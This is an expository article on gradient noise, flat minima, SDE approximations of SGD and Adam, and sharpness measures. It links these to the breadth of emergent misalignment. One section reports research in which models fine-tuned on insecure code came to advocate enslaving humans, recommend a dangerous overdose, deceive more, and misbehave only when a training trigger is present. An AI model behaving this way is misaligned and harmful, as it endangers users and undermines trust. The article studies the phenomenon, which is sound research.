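# Gradient Noise, Flat Minima and the Breadth of Behaviour Learned from Narrow Data

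## Training on samples, loss surfaces and the question of breadth

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Training is the search for parameter values that let the function perform its task, such as naming a handwritten digit or continuing a piece of text. Engineers usually base each adjustment on a new, small random sample of the data rather than all of it, so every adjustment carries some sampling error.

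A long-disputed line of work holds that this error helps by steering training towards "flat" solutions, where small changes to the parameters have little effect, and that flat solutions do better on data the network has never seen. Researchers found in 2025 that a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad example can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. If sampling error affects which solution training reaches, it might also affect how far such behaviour spreads.

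### How training on samples works

The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network does on the training data. A language model's loss on one example is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next, and the overall loss is the average over all examples. If the parameters are a position on a map, the loss is the height of the ground there, though this map may have billions of dimensions. The *gradient* is the list of slopes at the current position, one for each parameter. Each training step moves the parameters a short way downhill, and the *learning rate* sets how far they go for a given slope.

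Computing the gradient over all the data is slow. Each step therefore uses a *mini-batch*, a random sample of B training examples, where B is the batch size:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the mini-batch

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, give 32 to 512 as the typical range for B.

Suppose a model has one parameter and four training examples, whose slopes at the current position are −1, 1, 3 and 5. The gradient over all the data is their average, 2. A mini-batch of the first two examples gives 0, and a mini-batch of the last two gives 4. These errors of −2 and +2 are the *gradient noise*. They cancel over many draws, but a single step may be twice as long as it should be, or zero. Larger mini-batches have smaller errors on average, and *full-batch training*, which uses all the data in every step,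 has none.

An *epoch* is one pass through the training data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models on 5,400 coding examples with a batch size of 128, so one epoch took 43 updates. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used a batch size of 4 on the same kind of data. At that size, an epoch of 6,000 examples takes 1,500 updates, each using a much noisier gradient.

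Both groups used *fine-tuning*, which means further training a model that has already learned from a vast body of text, in this case on a small, specialised dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein did so with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting they used, LoRA builds the correction to that table by multiplying a 4,096-by-32 matrix by a 32-by-4,096 matrix. These two matrices hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the original count. Fine-tuning can then reach only corrections of this form, though there are still an enormous number of them.

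### Why many solutions fit the same data

If a model with two parameters, a and b, outputs a + b on a certain input, and its only training example requires that output to be 10, then every point on the line a + b = 10 fits, including (10, 0) and (3, 7). A second example may reduce the line to a single point. But as a rough rule, each number the training data specify removes at most one degree of freedom, so a network with billions of parameters that learns from a few thousand short examples has a great many left.

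Different settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data and still give different outputs on new data. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) showed this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on all 60,000 training images, one on 10% of them and one on 1%. All three fitted the 600 images in the smallest set, but the networks trained on more data recognised new digits more accurately. Better settings that fitted the 600 images therefore existed, but training on those images alone did not reach them. Networks can also fit images with random labels, so a low training loss does not guarantee accuracy on new cases.

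More than one set of parameters can fit the same training data, and the starting values, the learning rate, the size and order of the mini-batches and the number of steps together determine which one training reaches. A network *generalises* when it does well on unseen data, and the *generalisation gap* is the difference between its performance on the training data and on unseen data from the same source. Researchers disagree about whether gradient noise shifts training towards solutions with a small gap.

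### Curvature in a valley

The simplest loss surface is a valley with one parameter, w, and its lowest point at w = 0:

loss = ½ × h × w²

The number h is the second derivative of the loss. It measures *curvature*, the rate at which the slope changes as w moves. If h is 1, shifting w by 0.1 from the bottom of the valley raises the loss by 0.005. If h is 100, the same shift raises it by 0.5. Both valleys have the same lowest loss, so that value alone can't distinguish them. The wide valley is called a flat minimum and the narrow one a sharp minimum.

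With two parameters, a single curvature cannot describe the loss surface, because the surface may bend steeply in one direction and gently in another, and a move in one direction may change the slope in the other. The *Hessian* is the square table of all the second derivatives, with one row and one column for each parameter. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that a move along any one of them leaves the slopes along the others unchanged. Keskar and colleagues describe a sharp minimum as one where a significant number of these eigenvalues are large and positive, and a flat minimum as one where many are small.

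*Sharpness* is the general term for how fast the loss rises when the parameters move. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around the sharp minima they examined in real networks climbed steeply only within a small part of the space, about 5% of its dimensions in their example, and stayed fairly level in most other directions. The shape is like a canyon with a long, level floor and steep walls. Sharpness has several formal measures, which can rank the same two minima differently.

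### A model trained on insecure code

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues described in *Emergent Misalignment* a case in which the choice among solutions seemed to matter a great deal. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. When asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, the model sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* lists other answers, including advice to a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills. Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data.

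The model did not behave this way consistently. Its answers were sampled at random, so the same question could get an ordinary reply on one attempt and a disturbing one on the next, and the result is therefore a rate of misaligned answers. GPT-4o also served as the judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, answers scoring below 50 for coherence were discarded, and the rest were counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment.

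On eight questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Those eight were chosen after the fact because they brought out interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on the 48 preregistered questions. The lower figure is a better guide to how often the behaviour appears on questions that weren't chosen for their results. Later work has raised further doubts about how to measure misalignment, but the basic effect in GPT-4o has held up. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment and found more misalignment on all six of their benchmarks, including increases of 13.4 percentage points on a new set of 240 prompts and 23.1 points on a test of deception. But when they gave 12 open models the same kind of training, only two showed the effect in both runs.

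Two control datasets help narrow down the cause. One kept the users' requests but replaced the flawed code with secure code, and models trained on it showed no broad misalignment, so fine-tuning on code alone does not explain the effect. The other kept the flawed code word for word but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. These models also gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions. The difference must therefore lie in what the flawed code implies about the assistant that supplies it. Betley and colleagues suggested that flawed code points to bad intentions when the assistant does not disclose the flaws, but not when a teacher has asked for them.

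Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the same educational data and got almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When they added wording like that in the training data, mentioning class materials and legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The corresponding figure for GPT-4o trained on the educational data was only 0.3%, and the models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of question. So the educational framing did not always remove the misalignment, and in GPT-4.1 it confined some of it to prompts that resemble the training examples.

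Owain Evans, who co-wrote the paper, partly explained why the behaviour spreads in his talk *Emergent Misalignment*. A malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to write undisclosed security flaws, so each training step can lower the loss a little by making the assistant slightly more malicious. An assistant that was malicious in reply to coding requests but friendly in every other conversation would fit the data just as well. Evans argued that there is no pressure against the malice spreading, because every training example shows bad behaviour and none shows the assistant behaving well on some other subject.

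As with the 600 digits, fine-tuning on *narrow data*, examples from a single domain or task, allows at least two kinds of solution. A *narrow solution* changes the model's behaviour only in the trained domain, while a *broad solution* changes it everywhere. *Breadth* is how far the taught behaviour appears on prompts unlike the training examples, and it comes in degrees. Even the original insecure-code models were more misaligned when a question was formatted as a coding task.

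The training data can also determine how broadly a model misbehaves. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the user's message. Those models became misaligned when the trigger was present and behaved normally without it. The training set included examples of good behaviour, which a solution that was malicious everywhere would have fitted badly. Without such examples, the breadth of the misbehaviour depends on something other than the fit to the data.

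### From gradient noise to breadth

Gradient noise is one candidate for that something. The argument has three premises:

1. Gradient noise favours flat minima.
2. Flat minima generalise better.
3. On narrow data, the broad solution is the flatter one.

If all three hold, noisier training should give broader behaviour. If a developer fine-tunes the same model twice on the same insecure code, once with a small batch size and once with a large one, the small-batch run should produce more misalignment on unrelated questions, other things being equal. A higher learning rate should have a similar effect, because it scales up the whole step, including its error.

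The argument that gradient noise leads to flat minima starts from the fact that a random push of a given size raises the loss much more in a narrow valley than in a wide one. Keskar and colleagues suggested that noise therefore pushes the parameters out of sharp minima until they reach one too wide for the noise to move them out. A rival account needs no noise. As Fan and colleagues explain it, a minimum twice as flat along each of N parameters fills 2ᴺ times as much of the space, so almost any search is more likely to end up there. Evidence that training finds flat minima therefore does not by itself show that gradient noise is the reason.

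In 2016, Keskar and colleagues already called it "well known" that flat minima generalise better. Intuitively, the valley for unseen data has roughly the same shape as the valley for the training data, but its lowest point lies slightly to one side. If the displacement is 0.1, the bottom of the training valley has a loss on new data 0.005 above the minimum where h is 1, and 0.5 above it where h is 100. Description length gives a second justification. Parameters in a flat minimum can be rounded off without harm, so they take fewer bits to write down, and statistical models with shorter descriptions tend to do better on new data.

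The claim about the broad solution uses the same idea. "Be malicious" is a shorter rule than "be malicious when the request is about code". If the extra condition requires parameters to be set with some precision, the narrow solution should sit in a steeper valley. But a large language model can already tell a request for code from a request for advice, so adding the condition may require very little precision.

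If noise favours flat minima and the broad solution is the flatter one, then noise favours the broad solution. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about generalisation. The claim that flat minima generalise better adds plausibility, because it makes it sound natural that a flat solution would also have far-reaching effects. But "generalise" may have a different meaning in each case. Keskar and colleagues measured accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes the equivalent test for insecure code, which checked whether the model also wrote flawed code for 100 new coding prompts similar to the ones in training. A narrow solution and a broad one could get exactly the same score on that test. When Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment a surprising case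 of "out-of-distribution generalization", they mean behaviour on questions very different from the training data.

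## The continuous-time model of gradient noise

Training proceeds in separate steps, each with its own random error, and a long run of steps is hard to analyse directly. Much of the theory of gradient noise therefore replaces the steps with a *stochastic differential equation* (SDE), which describes continuous motion down the loss surface with random jitter. Physicists use the same kind of equation for a particle drifting through a warm fluid. In this model, a short calculation is enough to derive the claim that noise favours flat minima, but the result applies to real training only to the extent that the SDE approximates it well.

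### From separate steps to continuous motion

Take a network with one parameter, w, and write η (eta) for the learning rate. The update from the previous section, which researchers call *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), is then:

new w = old w − η × (slope of the full loss at w + gradient noise)

Suppose the slopes of individual training examples have variance σ² around their average. If training draws examples independently, so that the same example can come up twice in one mini-batch, the average slope over a mini-batch of B examples has an error with variance σ²/B. The four slopes in the earlier example, −1, 1, 3 and 5, have variance 5, so mini-batches of two give errors with variance 2.5.

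Now let a clock advance by η at each step, so that a stretch of time t contains t/η steps. If the slope hardly changes over that stretch, the parameter moves downhill by (t/η) × η × slope, which is just t × slope. The errors add up differently. Each one shifts the parameter by an amount with variance η²σ²/B, and the variances of independent errors add, so the total is (t/η) × η²σ²/B, or t × ησ²/B. The continuous process with the same drift and the same spread is:

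dw = −L′(w) dt + √(ησ²/B) dW

Here L′(w) is the slope of the full loss, and dW is a small increment of *Brownian motion*, a continuous random walk whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. With many parameters, σ² is replaced by a covariance matrix, which gives the size of the errors in each direction and how errors in different directions are correlated. This matrix can vary with w.

The derivation relies on three assumptions:

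- The run contains many small steps, so that a series of separate jolts can pass for continuous jitter.
- The errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, justify this with the central limit theorem. They assume that the mini-batch is much larger than one example, that the training set is much larger than the mini-batch, and that the gradients of single examples rarely take extreme values.
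- The learning rate is small for the curvature of the loss, so that the slope barely changes within a single step.

### Noise temperature and the linear scaling rule

The learning rate and the batch size enter the SDE only through the ratio η/B, which sets the strength of the noise, called the *noise temperature*. Doubling the batch size halves the variance of each gradient error, and so halves the variance added over a given stretch of time. Halving the learning rate has the same effect, because covering that time takes twice as many steps but each step adds only a quarter of the variance.

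This leads to the *linear scaling rule*, which is to multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. A run with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8 should then behave like one with a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4. The second run takes an eighth as many updates per epoch, but each update advances time in the SDE eight times as far, so the SDE predicts the same distribution of parameters for both runs after the same number of examples. Engineers found the rule by trial and error before theorists derived it, and they value it because large batches are easy to split across many processors.

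Many training runs also use *momentum*, which adds a fading sum of past gradients to each step. If each past gradient keeps a fraction m of its weight from one step to the next, the effective learning rate is η/(1 − m), and the temperature rises by the same factor. At the common setting of m = 0.9, the temperature is ten times as high as it would be without momentum.

### Where a noisy process settles

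If the noise has the same strength in every direction, researchers call it *isotropic*. Suppose it is also the same everywhere. A process that runs for long enough then forgets its starting point, and the share of time it spends at each position settles into a *stationary distribution*. At that stage two flows cancel. The slope carries probability downhill at a rate L′(w) × p(w), where p(w) is the probability density at w. The jitter spreads probability from crowded positions to emptier ones at a rate T × p′(w), where T = ησ²/(2B). Setting the sum of the two to zero and solving for p gives:

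p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T)

With a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 10 and σ² = 1, T is 0.005. A position where the loss is 0.005 above the minimum is then 37% as likely as the minimum, and a position where the loss is 0.05 above it is almost never occupied.

Suppose the loss surface has two equally deep wells, one with curvature 1 and the other with curvature 100. Near the bottom of a well with curvature h, the distribution is a bell curve with width √(T/h), so the probability of being in that well is proportional to 1/√h. The wide well therefore gets ten times the probability of the narrow one, or about 91% of the total. With more parameters, the ratios for each direction multiply. If the curvatures are 1 and 100 in each of three directions, the odds favor the wide well by 1,000 to 1, and with ten such directions they favor it by ten billion to 1.

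The temperature drops out of this ratio. When the wells are equally deep, the wide one is more likely because it has more room, and its advantage is the same at any temperature above zero. Temperature matters only when the narrow well is deeper. If it is deeper by an amount d, the odds in one dimension fall from 10 to 10 × exp(−d/T), and the two wells become equally likely when d is about 2.3 × T. A higher temperature therefore lets flatness outweigh a larger difference in loss. If a broad and a narrow solution fit the insecure-code data equally well, the odds between them under this stationary distribution do not depend on batch size. Batch size could affect those odds only through a difference in training loss, training that stops before it settles, or noise that is not isotropic.

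The last two both apply in practice. In a valley with curvature h, the effect of the SDE's starting point decays as exp(−ht). At a learning rate of 0.1, it falls to 37% of its initial size in about 10 steps when h is 1, but in about 10,000 steps when h is 0.001. An epoch of 43 updates, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning, would leave the flattest directions of such a surface far from settled, and crossing from one well to another would take additional time.

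Real gradient noise is not isotropic either. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review of the field, reports that in many large networks the noise is strongest along directions that closely match those of high curvature, and that its strength varies with position, which can move the parameters along a valley. The review concludes that simple thermal relaxation is generally a poor description of training. These findings undermine the exponential formula but not the SDE, which allows any covariance matrix.

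### An exact check in a single valley

The loss ½hw² is simple enough that we can compare the SDE with the real update exactly. Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, give the SDE's stationary variance for a quadratic valley with any number of parameters. For one parameter it is ησ²/(2Bh), which equals T/h.

In the real process, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh and adds an error with variance η²σ²/B. Once the variance V has stopped changing, it must satisfy V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²/B. Solving this gives:

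V = ησ²/(Bh(2 − ηh))

The real variance is therefore larger than the SDE's by a factor of 2/(2 − ηh). The table again uses a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 10 and σ² = 1.

| Curvature h | Variance in the SDE | Variance of the real process | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0053 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 2 |
| 19 | 0.00026 | 0.0053 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.00025 | never settles | none |

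At a curvature of 1, the SDE is off by about 5%. At 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so the parameter lands almost as far away on the other side of the minimum, and old errors take many steps to fade. The real process then spreads as widely as it does at a curvature of 1, while the SDE predicts a much smaller spread. At 20, the multiplier is −1, so errors never fade and the variance grows by 0.001 with every update. Above 20, the swings keep growing even without noise. The SDE remains stable at any positive curvature because continuous motion can't overshoot the minimum.

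Whatever the batch size, training cannot stay in a minimum if its curvature in any direction exceeds 2/η. A large learning rate therefore rules out sharp minima even in full-batch training. This mechanism does not involve gradient noise, and the SDE omits it. When a high learning rate leads to a flatter solution, the noise temperature may not be the reason.

The same calculation shows why the linear scaling rule must eventually fail. In the valley with curvature 1, raising the batch size from 10 to 80 and the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.8 leaves the SDE's variance at 0.0050, but the real variance rises from 0.0053 to 0.0083. At a batch size of 200, the rule gives a learning rate of 2, and the process no longer settles.

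Smith and colleagues saw this pattern in a real network, a Wide-ResNet image classifier trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They searched for the best learning rate at each batch size. The best rate grew in proportion to the batch size up to about 512, while accuracy on new images stayed level. Above 512, the best rate for SGD without momentum stopped rising and accuracy began to fall. They call the two regimes "noise dominated" and "curvature dominated", and were surprised by how sharp the transition often was.

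### Testing the model on real networks

*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that the SDE tracks SGD when the learning rate η is small. For a well-behaved quantity, such as the average loss, the two differ by at most a constant times η over any fixed stretch of time. The theorem does not give the size of the constant for a given network, so it cannot be used to show that a particular learning rate is small enough for the SDE to be accurate.

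Ankirchner and Perko (2024) point out that noise-free downhill motion satisfies a bound of the same order. In the valley, this is because noise-free motion ends with zero variance while the SDE gives ησ²/(2Bh), a difference proportional to η. The bound therefore cannot distinguish a model that gets the noise right from one that ignores it.

Experiments have to settle the question, but simulating the SDE directly requires the full gradient and the noise covariance at many points within each training step. One workaround is to simplify the noise. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) describes simulations that took steps a tenth the size of SGD's and assumed noise proportional to the training loss. Their curves resembled those of SGD, but the researchers chose the constant of proportionality separately in each setting to match the training run, so the result provides little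 evidence about whether the SDE predicts the right amount of noise.

Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a more faithful method, which they named SVAG (stochastic variance amplified gradient). It replaces each training step with l smaller ones, each with a learning rate of η/l. Smaller steps alone would reduce the noise, so SVAG amplifies it to compensate. Each small step draws two independent mini-batches and combines their gradients with these weights:

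(1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2

When l is 5, the weights are 2 and −1. They sum to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, but their squares sum to 5, so the noise has five times the variance. Five such steps then contribute as much noise in total as one ordinary step. When l is 1, the weights are 1 and 0, which is plain SGD. As l grows, the process provably approaches the SDE, with an error proportional to 1/l. If the training curves stay the same as l rises, the SDE describes the original run well.

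Li and colleagues applied SVAG to a 32-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, with values of l from 1 to 32. At a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, the accuracy curves agreed across these values. At a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, the curves for larger l converged to a path that ordinary SGD did not follow. The linear scaling rule also broke down at this setting. In such failures, the SDE continued to perform well while SGD got worse, so the SDE would have overestimated SGD's performance at the large batch size.

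Their theory gives a condition under which the approximation must fail for networks with normalisation layers, where multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. Let N be the total variance of the mini-batch noise and G the squared length of the full gradient, both measured once training has levelled off. If N is smaller than G, SGD and the SDE differ by a factor of more than √2 in at least one of three quantities: the squared size of the weights, the squared length of the gradient, or the noise variance. The single valley behaves similarly, although it is not a network of this kind. There N/G equals (2 − ηh)/(ηh). This ratio is 19 at a curvature of 1, where the SDE works well, and 1/19 at a curvature of 19, where the SDE is wrong by a factor of 20.

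With a related theorem, one can predict from a single run at a small batch size where linear scaling will fail. If N is three times G at a batch size of 128, then by the same √2 standard linear scaling must fail at batch sizes above 1,024. Li and colleagues tested such predictions on three image networks and found that test error rose near the predicted batch sizes.

These results support the SDE for image classifiers at ordinary batch sizes, where noise outweighs the full gradient. The success of the linear scaling rule is weaker evidence, because the rule can hold when the SDE does not. Li and colleagues construct a case in which each example's gradient is a random count drawn from a Poisson distribution. The sum of the counts has the same distribution however the examples are split into batches, so the rule holds exactly at every batch size. But the final position follows a Poisson distribution,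 not the Gaussian the SDE predicts.

### Whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed

In that example, the SDE fails only because the noise is not Gaussian. In real networks, the main dispute over the Gaussian assumption is whether the noise has *heavy tails*, meaning that very large values occur far more often than they would under a Gaussian distribution. In the most extreme cases the variance is infinite, so σ² and the noise temperature are undefined. The process then makes sudden long jumps, called Lévy flights. It can leave a well in a single jump, so the height of the barrier matters less than it does for a process that leaves by small random steps.

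In 2019, Umut Simsekli and colleagues reported noise of this kind in an image classifier. They estimated the *tail index* α, which is 2 for a Gaussian and lower for distributions with infinite variance. Their estimator sums numbers in blocks and measures how fast the sums grow with block size. The sum of 100 independent Gaussian numbers is typically about 10 times as large as one of them, but about 100 times as large if the distribution has α = 1 instead.

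Li and colleagues proved that this method can mistake Gaussian noise for heavy-tailed noise. The method assumes that the numbers are independent, but the errors in different parameters of a network are often related. If all 100 numbers in a block are copies of the same Gaussian value, their sum is 100 times that value, and the estimator gives α = 1. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, they replaced the mini-batch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, and test accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 89.4% for SGD. Extreme values therefore contributed little to accuracy in that network, whatever the shape of the real noise. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* also argues that the noise has finite variance and is nearly Gaussian.

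By contrast, the evidence from language models suggests that gradient noise is heavy-tailed. Li and colleagues cite measurements on BERT, an early language model from Google, in which the estimated variance had not converged after ten million samples. A plausible cause is that some words are far more common than others, so a mini-batch containing rare words can produce an unusual gradient. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy tails in nanoGPT, a small language model, both at the start of training and after 4,000 steps. The paper relies partly on the disputed estimator, but it also plots the noise in randomly chosen parameters against a Gaussian and finds too many large values. Such plots can show that the noise isn't Gaussian, but they can't establish that its variance is infinite.

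Several studies now model gradient noise with distributions that fall between the Gaussian and those with infinite variance, as in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under $\beta$-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026). Others add heavy tails on purpose. The training method in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) multiplies the natural gradient noise by a random factor that is occasionally very large. Such experiments show what heavy tails would do, but not how often they occur naturally. Many training runs use gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length and so limits the largest jumps.

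The Gaussian assumption appears safe enough for predicting the accuracy of image classifiers. For language models, σ² may be hard to estimate or may depend heavily on rare examples, so a noise temperature calculated from it is less reliable.

### Adam and the square-root rule

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain SGD. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. As a result, a parameter with consistently large gradients doesn't get proportionately larger updates. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at every update, a step called weight decay.

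Adaptive gradient algorithms divide the mini-batch gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, which changes how noise and batch size interact. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) show this in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* with a loss that has the same slope g everywhere. Let η be the learning rate, B the batch size and s the standard deviation of the mini-batch noise, which is proportional to 1/√B. If the noise is much larger than the slope, the average squared gradient is close to s², so each step is roughly η/s times the mini-batch gradient. After k steps, the parameter has moved by about kηg/s on average, with a variance of about kη². To keep both the average movement and the variance the same when the batch size changes, η must be proportional to √B and k to 1/B.

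This is the *square-root scaling rule*, under which quadrupling the batch size requires doubling the learning rate. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 4 is equivalent to raising the learning rate 32-fold under SGD but only about 5.7-fold under Adam. Varying the batch size in a fine-tuning experiment with Adam should therefore change the effective noise much less than the SGD formula predicts.

The full rule also adjusts Adam's running averages. The settings β₁ and β₂ determine the fraction of each average that carries over to the next step. When the batch size grows by a factor κ, the rule multiplies both 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ. If β₁ starts at 0.9, a common setting, a fourfold increase in batch size lowers it to 0.6. An increase of more than tenfold would make β₁ negative, so the rule can't apply.

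Malladi and colleagues tested the rule on image and language models. For two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, accuracy at batch sizes of 256 and 8,192 differed by at most three percentage points. They also adapted SVAG to Adam, and the simulated curves stayed close to the real ones. But their SDE approximation is valid only when the noise dominates the gradient, and they prove that no such approximation can exist when the gradient is much larger than the noise.

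Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues object to the reasoning behind both scaling rules, arguing that a rule can preserve the SDE without preserving the dynamics. Suppose the batch size and learning rate of SGD both grow eightfold. If each step represents an amount of time equal to the new learning rate, the SDE is the same as before. If each step still represents the old amount of time, the same run has a different SDE, which moves eight times as fast. Both equations are valid approximations, but only the second reflects that each update now goes further. They prefer to justify the linear rule by the loss at which training levels off, which the rule does preserve.

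For SGD, the disagreement is partly about whether to compare the two runs after the same number of examples, when they match, or after the same number of updates, when they differ. The objection is stronger for adaptive methods. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues note that the square-root rule also changes the starting value of the rescaled average of squared gradients, so the two runs do not solve the same problem even if the equation is identical. They add that the earlier SDE is accurate mainly near a minimum, where the gradient is small compared with the noise.

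They derived a new SDE for Adam that does not require noise to dominate, and it followed the loss more closely than the earlier SDE in tests on four small networks. They computed the full gradient and added artificial Gaussian noise, so they were testing the use of continuous time, not whether real mini-batch noise is Gaussian. Their scaling rule still multiplies the learning rate by √κ, but it multiplies 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by √κ instead of κ, and also multiplies weight decay by √κ.

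The new equations also imply that Adam responds less strongly to noise than SGD does. In a simple valley, doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples SGD's stationary variance but only doubles Adam's. With AdamW, the variance approaches a ceiling as the noise grows. SignSGD, a simplified relative of Adam, is also less sensitive than SGD to heavy-tailed noise. It uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every parameter by the same fixed amount, so an enormous gradient causes no larger a step than a small one. When Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise with noise of infinite variance, the coefficient for SignSGD's downhill motion near a minimum fell only from about 0.80 to 0.71, in conditions where SGD would diverge.

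Work since 2025 has extended these models without settling on one scaling rule. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a family of possible rules, one of which agrees with the square-root rule. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports that the best learning rate and weight decay for AdamW carried over between batch sizes when the researchers rescaled them with an SDE-based square-root rule, but not otherwise. *A Stochastic--Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) derives another SDE for Adam in the limit where the learning rate goes to zero and the batch size goes to infinity. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned with a batch size of 4, which is far from that limit.

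The broadest test so far found no scaling rule that always works. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) compared 216 scaling rules on a language model and 648 on an image classifier, using Muon, a newer optimiser, for weight matrices and AdamW for the remaining parameters. The best rule for the language model left the learning rates unchanged as the batch size grew, while the best rule for the image classifier raised them in proportion to the square root of the batch size. On the language model, the SDE-based rule did worse than making no adjustment once batches reached about a million tokens, eight times the starting size.

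Dang and colleagues traced the problem to differences between directions. In a valley with noise, the best learning rate for a sign-based optimiser grows with roughly the square root of the batch size in directions where noise is strong relative to curvature, and closer to linearly where curvature is strong relative to noise, so a single learning rate can't suit both kinds of direction. To test this in a language model, they raised the batch size sixteenfold partway through training but kept small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions. Over the next 8% of training, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss that the larger batch had caused. Keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions instead changed the extra loss by at most 3%.

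## What it means for a minimum to be flat

A single curvature was enough to describe the width of each well in the previous section. A real network's loss has a curvature in every direction of parameter space, and researchers combine these curvatures into one number in several ways. Some of the resulting measures can give very different values for two networks that compute the same function.

### Measures of sharpness

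The *largest Hessian eigenvalue* is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most sharply. The *Hessian trace* is the sum of the curvatures along a full set of mutually perpendicular directions, which equals the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries.

Other measures move the parameters and record how much the training loss L rises. If w is the full list of parameters and ε a displacement, then:

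average rise = average of L(w + ε) − L(w) over random ε

worst-case rise = largest L(w + ε) − L(w) for any ε of length ρ or less

For the average rise, each entry of ε usually comes from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation ρ (rho). At a minimum, when ρ is small, the average rise is about ½ρ² times the trace of the Hessian, and the worst-case rise is about ½ρ² times its largest eigenvalue.

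A loss with 100 parameters could have two minima with different shapes. One is a canyon, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0 in the other 99. The other is a bowl, with a curvature of 2 in all 100 directions.

| Measure | Canyon | Bowl | Flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 2 | Bowl |
| Trace | 100 | 200 | Canyon |
| Average rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Canyon |
| Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | Bowl |

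The sharp minima that Keskar and colleagues examined in real networks were closer to the canyon.

The Hessian also describes the loss only very close to a point. A loss of 10,000 × w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, so the trace and the largest eigenvalue are both zero. Yet the loss rises by 1 at w = 0.1, twice as much as in a quadratic valley with a curvature of 100. It is therefore the sharper of the two under a worst-case measure with a radius of 0.1.

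Keskar and colleagues defined sharpness as the largest rise in loss when each parameter w can move by up to a small fraction of |w| + 1, divided by one plus the loss at the minimum. Finding the true maximum would have taken too much computation, so they approximated it with ten iterations of an optimiser. They also repeated the search in random 100-dimensional subspaces, in case a rise confined to a tiny part of the space was misleading them.

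In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) turned the worst-case rise into a training method called SAM. Each SAM step moves a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, returns to the starting point and applies that gradient. They also proposed *m-sharpness*, the average of the worst-case rises computed separately for small groups of m examples. It is at least as large as the worst-case rise for all the data, because each group can have its own worst direction.

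*Adaptive* sharpness lets large weights move further than small ones. In the version that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, the displacement of each weight is measured as a fraction of the weight's own size. For small ρ, the average version is:

adaptive average rise ≈ ½ρ² × sum of (diagonal Hessian entry × weight²)

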